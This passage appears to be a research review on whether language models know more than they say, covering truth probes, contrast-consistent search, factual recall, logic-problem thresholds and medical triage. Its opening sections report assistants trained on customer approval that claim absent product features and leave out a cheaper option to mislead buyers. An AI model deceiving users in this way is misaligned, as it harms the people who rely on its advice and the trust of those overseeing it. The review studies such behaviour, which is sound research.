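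The claim rates are better evidence because they do not depend on the belief question. A model that could no longer use the product list would claim the feature equally often in all three conditions. The trained Llama-3-8b claimed it in 97.8% of replies when it was present, 84.5% when it was not specified and 67.9% when it was absent, so the list was still affecting its replies. This counts against confusion as the whole explanation, and equally against complete indifference, since the model claimed the feature least often when the list ruled it out.

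There is good evidence that the model had access to the relevant fact, because the fact was in its prompt and the earlier version usually reported it. The evidence is weaker that the model represented the fact internally while writing a particular false reply. A probe on its activations during the reply could test this directly, but the researchers did not use one.

They also calculated the index for two commercial models that had not had the extra training, and the values were close to the maximum, at 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These look damning but mean little. The test used only scenarios in which the assistant knew of a real flaw in what it was recommending, and asked whether it believed in the flaw and whether it disclosed it. A model that believed in every flaw would have almost the same belief each time, and a number that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with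 anything else. An assistant that disclosed nearly every flaw could get the same score. (The paper prints a correlation of −0.48 beside the 0.952, which by its own formula would give 0.52. The printed correlations appear to be ten times too large.)

### Frankfurt's bullshitter and the polite liar

The index takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes bullshitting from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter's motive as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". What the bullshitter says may be true, but only by luck, so on this account a shop assistant who praises every product is bullshitting even about the good ones.

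An assistant that always says a product has a feature, without checking the list, is hard to tell from a selective liar by its claims alone. The liar checks the list every time and lies only when the truth would lose the sale, so it also says yes whether the feature is present or absent. The index is undefined for both because neither ever denies a feature, so it cannot distinguish them, although only the assistant that never checks is indifferent in Frankfurt's sense. The trained model was less likely to claim a feature when it was absent, which suggests that it was not simply failing to check.

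Philosophers also dispute whether the concept of bullshit applies to a machine. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, observes that existing definitions assume a bullshitter has mental states. Liang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model's representation of reality is a functional equivalent of belief, and that the outcomes it prioritises are a functional equivalent of intent. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, would avoid the question by judging the text rather than the process behind it, and concludes that only some of what language models produce is bullshit. That approach could classify a sales pitch without measuring belief, but it could not find a gap between what a model knows and what it says.

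DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that the structure of RLHF produces indifference to truth, without any need for an intention to deceive. Raters prefer fluent, complete and confident answers, and they mark down answers that admit uncertainty. A reward built on these preferences doesn't measure truth separately, so an assistant that lacks the facts earns more reward by politely making something up than by admitting ignorance.

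By the same argument, good internal confidence estimates would not be enough. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, users cannot tell that they should doubt any of them. DeVilling argues that developers should reward a model for matching the firmness of its language to its evidence.

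*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and its central step is open to challenge because the reward needs no separate term for truth if the people giving approval can recognise it. For example, a customer who already knows that an oven has no quick-start button will not be pleased to hear that it has one. Rewarding approval should therefore produce indifference to the truth mainly about things that the rater cannot check, which in the shopping task included every feature of every product. *The BS-Meter* (2024) similarly objects to the view that chatbots necessarily produce bullshit, on the grounds that developers can modify them not to be indifferent to the truth.

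*RLHS* tests this by training other copies of the models in the same way, except that the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing the better shop. The reward was still approval, but Llama-2-7b's usefulness ended at +0.18 instead of −0.71. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b, the first trained on immediate approval and the second on approval given after the customer learned the outcome. At first, the two groups were about equally satisfied (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once people learned what they had bought, the first group's rating fell to 2.65, while the second group's was 3.71. The first group regretted 64% of purchases and the second 23%. This study did not include the original model, so it cannot show how much worse than before the first version had become.

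Training with hindsight still left some incentive to mislead. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The list showed that both option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, had them, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A and would have found that its racks were adjustable. Customers in this training learned nothing about the products they had not bought, so they could not penalise the assistant for leaving out the cheaper one.

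## Factual questions: right answers recognised but not given

In the shopping task, the relevant fact was in the prompt. When a model answers a trivia question, the fact has to come from its weights, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model never learned it. To show a gap, researchers need evidence that the model can recognise the right answer even though it gives a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues found such evidence in three open models. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but a probe on its activations ranked that answer above every wrong one.

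### Early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a fact about something else, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. Then they trained a small neural network to classify the sentences from a model's activations, always testing it on a topic left out of its training data.

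The classifier was right 71% of the time on average with activations from the best layer of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. OPT's own answers about whether each sentence was true were right only about 54% of the time, even after the prompt gave it several solved examples. A classifier trained on the representations of BERT, an older language model, also scored 54%, so the wording alone probably did not reveal which sentences were true.

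Azaria and Mitchell offer three reasons why a model might produce a sentence that its activations indicate is false. One is that it generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. It might write that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of", a common way to introduce an African country. But Tiztoutine is in Morocco, a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and in their example it ends with "Niger".

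Probability can also be split between several correct wordings. Suppose three correct wordings have a probability of 20% each and a single wrong answer has 40%. A program that picks the most probable answer will output the wrong one, even though the correct wordings total 60%. The last explanation, which like the others involves no concealment, is that many programs choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they sometimes pick an unlikely one that makes the answer false.

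### A truth direction without labels

A classifier trained on human labels can learn only what people think is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe to turn the activations for each version into a probability that it is true. The training has no right answers to aim for. It simply makes this penalty as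 small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could satisfy this term alone by giving every answer a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
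| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

In the first row, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to give a probability of 0.85 that cats are mammals. Swapping p(yes) and p(no) would not change the penalty, so the penalty cannot show which end of the probe's scale means "true". The researchers evaluated the probe using whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

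Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The clearest sign of a gap came when Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

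The method assumes that few features other than truth satisfy its condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse to every other question. Its penalty would be zero, but it would answer yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are spiders mammals?".

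The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews, where the question was whether each review was positive. When they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the probes instead learned to sort the prompts perfectly by the added word.

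In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Christiano and colleagues had feared a similar problem with the AI guarding the diamond, where a search for what the model knows might instead find what some person believes.

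The activations still contained the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, the positive and negative reviews were partly separate, though less clearly than Alice's two opinions. The result is therefore evidence against this search method, but it doesn't show that latent knowledge is absent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains the failure by noting that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

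### Ranking the answers to one question

Even with good labels, a probe that classifies single statements might detect only that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having any idea of the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which a score ranks the correct answer higher.

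They used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and recorded the probability that it would judge the answer correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had processed the question and answer.

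One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for two correct answers and three wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Generating it | Adjusted for length | Judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
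| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

By the probability of generating them, "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but loses to "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. Asking the model to judge each answer raises K to 0.5. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The probe gets every pair right, so K is 1. (The original list had a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis, which raises the three external values to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.625.)

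A perfect K does not mean certainty. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.080.

Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked who a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label a musician was signed to. Each had one clear answer that was hard to guess. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step and 1,000 more by random sampling, then added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking and estimated its accuracy at above 99%.

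The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external score, and it is the main reason that Llama's gap was so small. Some of what a model's answers leave out can therefore be recovered without a probe, by asking it to check a candidate. (In the logic test too, most of the information missing from the answers was already present in the answer scores.)

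A probe might also learn facts from its own training examples instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, companies and works in the training questions out of the test. They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions and answers without the model's later layers. On new questions, these classifiers were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, while the probe was right 64% of the time.

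These checks do not account for the probe's training on 2,000 questions with marked answers, which the external scores lacked. Some of the gap may therefore come from this training rather than from information found only in the activations. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on the same examples to judge answers.

### Answers a model almost never gives

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer and checked where the probe ranked it. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked it first although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter standard, which required that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

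An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so these answers were probably rarer than that. "Volvo Buses" was one of the answers that never appeared, although the model sometimes produced "Volvo". Sampling more answers is a common way to improve a model's accuracy, but it can hardly help with an answer this rare.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the final answer from the 1,000 samples. This raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the models took the most probable token at each step. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

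The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked a correct answer for only a little more than half of those. Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet its accuracy rose the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%. K depends on how every wording of the right answer ranks against the wrong ones, while choosing an answer requires only that a correct one ranks first. A large gap in K therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many more questions a model could get right.

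*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar mismatch using 30 samples per question. On some questions, a model gave a wrong answer most of the time and the right one only occasionally, yet a probe could often pick out the right one. This shows that a model can encode that an answer is correct even if it rarely gives that answer. The method works only if the right answer is among the samples, so it could not have found cases in which the model never gave it.

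Orgad and colleagues also found that information about correctness was strongest in the activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". But probes trained on one kind of task worked poorly on others, which is evidence against a single truth direction that works for every subject.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

A probe can also predict a model's errors without detecting anything about what the model knows. If a user asks who won a prize in 2025 and the model's training data ended in 2024, the answer will probably be wrong, and a classifier given only the year could predict this. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much predictive information a model's activations add to such clues.

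Kazei used Google's Gemini to generate 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Some were about events after Qwen's training data ended, and others were about obscure earlier facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The probe read Qwen's activations just before the model began to answer and predicted whether the answer would be correct. Other classifiers made the same prediction from the question alone, using its words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty.

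Overall, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points better on questions from before the cut-off and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. When Kazei repeated the test on many balanced subsets, the overall advantage remained, but the results for the two narrower groups were consistent with no advantage.

The activations were 7.4 points better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had refused and steered it away from refusing. With the strongest steering, the model gave wrong answers to 77% of them and still refused 17%, so it answered at most two correctly. The model was not withholding right answers when it refused these questions. But every refusal in the study concerned events after the cut-off, about which the model had probably learned little, so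 the test gives little evidence about refusals on subjects that a model did learn about.

The advantage for correctness was not this small in every model. Kazei repeated the test with two standard sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows, in percentage points, the probe's advantage over the best classifier that saw only the question.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
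|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Model size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Refusals do not explain most of it either, because Llama's advantage on PopQA was still 20.8 points when Kazei left them out. Of the two probes, only Llama's also worked on question sets other than the one it was trained on.

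Kazei suggests that the cause may be a stage of Llama's post-training in which Meta taught its models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published descriptions of Qwen3 mention no such stage. The two families differ in many other ways, so a test of this explanation would have to change only this stage.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. Kazei's probe had to predict success before the model had written an answer, and a hard question can often be recognised from the question alone. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so the year, subject and difficulty were identical for every candidate and could not help to rank them. The weak result for Qwen3-1.7B is therefore no reason to doubt the rankings in the larger models.

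Their probe's task was also easier because the model had already processed the candidate answer. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise it in a list. The Volvo example likewise shows that Gemma's activations favoured "Volvo Buses" once the model had processed those words, but not that the model represented this answer while producing "BMW".

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish between errors caused by a strong but misleading association and errors that are closer to guesses. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together. If it gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it is probably guessing.

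To separate the two kinds, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its answer probabilities changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. By this standard, 1,406 of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers were association-driven and 7,381 were not.

Probes distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUC of up to 0.93, but reached only 0.69 for association-driven errors. Page views for the subject's Wikipedia article, which use no information from the model, gave AUCs of 0.87 and 0.48 respectively. Much of what a probe detects therefore seems to be whether the model has learned much about the subject, which the subject's fame already predicts well. This fits Kazei's finding that the question alone predicts many errors. The difference between 0.69 and 0.48 suggests that the activations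 contain some further information about correctness, but not enough for a reliable detector.

The same limit appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions instead of answering them wrongly. After training on guesses, it refused 82% of new questions that it would have guessed at, but also 29.5% of questions that it had answered correctly before. After training on association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

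Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The Volvo question is a possible exception, since "B58" is strongly associated with BMW and the probe still ranked both correct answers first. But Gekhman and colleagues did not separate their questions by kind of error, so their average could come mostly from cases where the wrong candidates were guesses.

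Running both tests on the same models would help to settle this. Kazei proposes reading the activations at the answer tokens, as Orgad and colleagues did, and comparing the probe with the same question-only classifiers. Using Qwen3-1.7B's activations to rank several candidate answers would be just as informative. If the right answers rank first, the model has the knowledge but cannot predict its own success. If they do not, this small model may have less hidden knowledge than the models Gekhman and colleagues tested.

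## Logic problems: where a correct verdict is lost before the answer

Unlike a trivia question, a logic problem gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, and researchers know the right answer because they built the problem. Villuri and colleagues used such problems to find where a small model's correct verdict is lost. Most of the information about the verdict was still present in the model's scores for YES and NO, and was lost only when the program turned those scores into a word.

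### The problems and their controls

The 1,200 problems came from 30 proof patterns, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each of the resulting 600 sets of premises appeared twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit. Most edits made a positive statement negative or a negative one positive. A few swapped two words in the conclusion. In one true conclusion, for example, an application builds successfully and the testing system marks a module as tested. In the false version, the module builds successfully and the testing system marks the application as tested.

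The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It answered YES to all 1,200 problems and to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Reordering the options did not change its answers. When the researchers negated the question, the model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were wrong because they were for false conclusions, for which the right answer was now YES.

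A probe could score well by memorising the 30 patterns, so Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pattern. The probe's AUC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 for each pattern. With a fixed cut-off, it classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, while the model's answers were correct for 50%.

These scores could overstate how many proofs the model had checked, because a false conclusion may sound odd even without the premises, especially if it contains a misplaced "not". With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions. The best evidence that the model did check proofs comes from 46 false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things and so sounded about as plausible as the true ones. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

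### A threshold in the wrong place

The model answers YES when its logit margin is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins than false ones, so the margin separated the two with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. But every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model answered YES to every conclusion, including the false ones.

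Five invented margins show the problem and its repair:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| C | Yes | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| D | No | 2.7 | YES | NO |
| E | No | 2.1 | YES | NO |

These margins average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.66, so their average is 4.4 standard deviations above zero. With the threshold at zero, only the answers to the three valid conclusions are right. Raising the threshold to 3.0 makes four of the five answers right without changing any margin. No threshold can get all five right, because C is valid but has a lower margin than D, which is invalid.

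For the real model, Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 patterns and applied it to the 30th, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needs no labelled examples, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. The best threshold also depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question was 77% to 83% accurate on phrasings with a similar offset, and 63% to 75% accurate where the offset differed by two standard deviations.

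Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after), and the problems stayed in roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.79). The examples therefore mostly shifted the line between YES and NO and did little to improve the model's logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than moving the threshold did, perhaps because the model did more of the logic as it wrote.

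The same account fits other models and prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. The account failed when arbitrary letters replaced the answer words. In one such version, the margin of the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked false conclusions above valid ones. The model had evidently distinguished them but attached the verdict to the wrong letter, an error that changing the threshold cannot correct.

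Biases towards one answer are common. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who "might" be at a party will probably be there. Only nine models were right more than half the time both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no. Qwen3-0.6B again said yes to nearly everything, and on questions without a negation it judged 99.7% of valid inferences correctly but only 3.0% of invalid ones. Other models favoured no. The researchers recorded only the answers, so they could not tell which of these models still had a usable ranking of valid inferences above invalid ones.

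In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) examined the scores for each answer on problems with three possible answers. For one true statement, Qwen3.5-9B scored "true" at −5.89, "false" at −6.18 and "unknown" at −3.49, so it answered "unknown". The researchers added 3.25 to every "true" score and 1.55 to every "false" score, which put "true" first at −2.64. They chose these constants without seeing the correct answers, solely to make the three answers about equally frequent. On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the correction raised accuracy from 33.3%, which is chance, to 60.2%.

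Much of that rise comes from how Yan and colleagues scored the answers, which was by the probability of the whole answer string, including a closing tag. When they compared only the first token of each answer, the same model was right 56.8% of the time without any correction.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance. The AUCs of the margin and the probe are enough to tell these reasons apart.

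| Regime | Margin | Probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold, or a prompt that moves it |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only a method that uses the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, because there is no verdict to recover |

"Concealed" means that the model's activations separate valid from false conclusions along one direction, while the model computes its answer along another. The term does not imply any intention to hide something.

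The gap on the logic test was mostly due to miscalibration. The probe beat the margin by 0.076, and only this remainder required access to the activations. A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions, because that gap depends on how a model ranks several answers, and adding a constant to every answer's score would not change the ranking.

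In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) identify one set of directions in the model's activations that carries knowledge and another that carries the prediction, and they reduce the gap by aligning the two. To see how much misalignment mattered in the logic test, Villuri and colleagues measured how well the direction the model uses for its answer separated valid conclusions from false ones. It separated them 75% as well as the probe's direction in Qwen3-0.6B and equally well in Qwen3-4B.

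None of their tests produced a pure case of concealment, but Qwen3.5-2B came closer in experiments by Yan and colleagues. On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, a probe was right 66.1% of the time, but correcting the answer scores raised the model's accuracy only from 33.3% to 38.1%.

The maze task, in which the model judges whether an ant ends at a given position, checked that the method can also find no hidden verdict. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer, and a position-only probe scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, there was almost no verdict to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had partly worked out the position, and more of that information was missing from its answer scores than in the logic test.

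A model can be good at solving problems and still fail to mark down faulty solutions to them. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models maths solutions with correct final answers but faulty reasoning, such as a missing step. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Yet GPT-5 marked down only 51.6% of the faulty solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%.

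The researchers used probes to look for the missing verdict in an open model, gpt-oss-20B. A probe trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly did worse than chance on the ones that had fooled it. This alone proves little, because the probe could have learned to predict the model's grade. But a second probe, trained partly on solutions that had fooled the model, did little better than chance on such solutions. As far as a linear probe can detect, the model did not hold a correct verdict that it failed to give.

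### Larger models

Villuri and colleagues repeated the logic test with larger versions of Qwen3. In the "forced choice" row, the program compares only the scores for YES and NO. In the "free answer" row, the model can write any text.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
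| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the margins were spread around zero and the threshold needed no adjustment. The probe's advantage over the margin had shrunk to about 0.01. A probe was still of some use, giving the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 problems that the model got wrong.

The largest model's free answers were worse than the middle one's for a different reason. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. It answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. Marking the 113 replies as wrong would underestimate the model's logical ability, since its internal verdict and its threshold were both sound.

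The study tested no model above 8 billion parameters and used only artificial problems in English, so the trend may differ outside those conditions. The researchers also did not alter the activations to test whether the model uses what the probe detects, so the meaning of the probe's extra 0.076 is uncertain. This does not weaken the threshold result, because the margin determines the answer in a forced choice. Preference training alone cannot explain the offset, since the base version of the smallest model already had one.

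### When the model writes its own conclusion

Many earlier claims of hidden knowledge come from experiments in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also ran this kind of experiment, asking models to write the conclusion. The probes seemed to work, but a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, also predicted correctness. For Qwen3-4B, when other language models judged correctness strictly, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot from the text alone.

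The grading method can also create a false signal. If an answer counts as correct because it shares keywords with the right one, a probe that detects wording will appear to detect correctness. A high probe score in this kind of experiment is therefore not enough to show that the activations contain anything beyond the text, although they may.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much activations add to other information available for detecting errors, including the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to supply the official identifiers of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and the detector had to catch invented ones. Adding activations raised the detector's AUC by only 0.004. There was little room for improvement, since with another model the identifier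 alone gave an AUC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer reveals less, activations raised the AUC by 0.039.

### Classifying what a request requires

*Structured but Silent* tests models on classifying users' requests, and compares probes only with what a model writes, not with its answer scores. The categories combine three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, as booking a flight does. For example, working out an 18% tip on an $85 bill and adding the total to an expense report needs no outside information, but it needs a calculation and changes a record.

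The researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activations just before the model began to reply, and tested them on 920 others. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the models were asked to state the classification themselves, with definitions and four examples in the prompt, they got all three right for 54% to 69%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest difference was over whether a request needed outside information, where the probe was right 97.3% of the time and the model 78.8%.

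This is weak evidence that the models knew the classification and failed to state it. A classifier that used only words and letter sequences, without a language model, got 86.0% right after the same training, far more than any of the models got right in their own statements. Much of the probes' advantage may therefore come from their 1,600 labelled examples, which could convey the researchers' rules better than a definition and four examples. One rule treats "find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing, even if the user probably intends to book.

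The activations contained information that simple word counts missed. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that asks for a number from a report titled "Current Stock" but already supplies the number. Llama's probes got 60.5% of these completely right, while the best classifier that didn't use the activations got 38.6%. Comparing the model's scores for each label would help show whether its stated classifications had a bias like the one in the logic test or lacked the information altogether.

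*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related judgement, whether a task needs a tool. The researchers gave six models access to tools such as calculators and search, and the models often used them needlessly. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. Before the model replied, probes predicted this label with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

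They then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the reply, which committed the model to either answering directly or using a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The probe's prediction was useful, but it may have reflected how hard the task looked more than any judgement the model had made about its own abilities. Kazei found that the wording of a factual question can be enough to predict many of a model's failures.

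## Medical messages: hazards registered inside and missed in the reply

A model that sorts patients' messages can do serious harm by reassuring someone who needs urgent care. In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 45.1% of the hazards in a set of messages, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. The paper tested ways to correct such mistakes by editing what happens inside the model, but the most successful edit corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

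### The messages and the grading

The set contained 400 messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, a dangerous combination of drugs or a child's overdose. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these described a hazard. Three physicians decided which messages described a hazard.

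The prompt presented the message as one passed on by a care coordinator. It instructed the model to identify any hazard and recommend an action, or to give reassurance if there was none. A program then searched the model's free-text reply for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care", "call your doctor" and "same day", and counted any match as a detection. By this test, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages.

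The phrase list was too narrow. Qwen often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is a natural way to address a care coordinator but was not on the list. When the researchers refined the list, the number of hazards caught rose from 65 to 105 out of 144 (72.9%), so at least 40 of the 79 apparent misses were probably grading errors.

Other ways of grading free text have similar problems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four emergencies. When the models had to choose a letter for the level of care, 17% of their answers were too low. When they answered patient-style versions in free text, graders marked 50% as too low, but all of those answers advised the patient to see someone the same day. The phrase list in the Qwen study would have counted "same day"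 as a detection.

### A ranking score minus a detection rate

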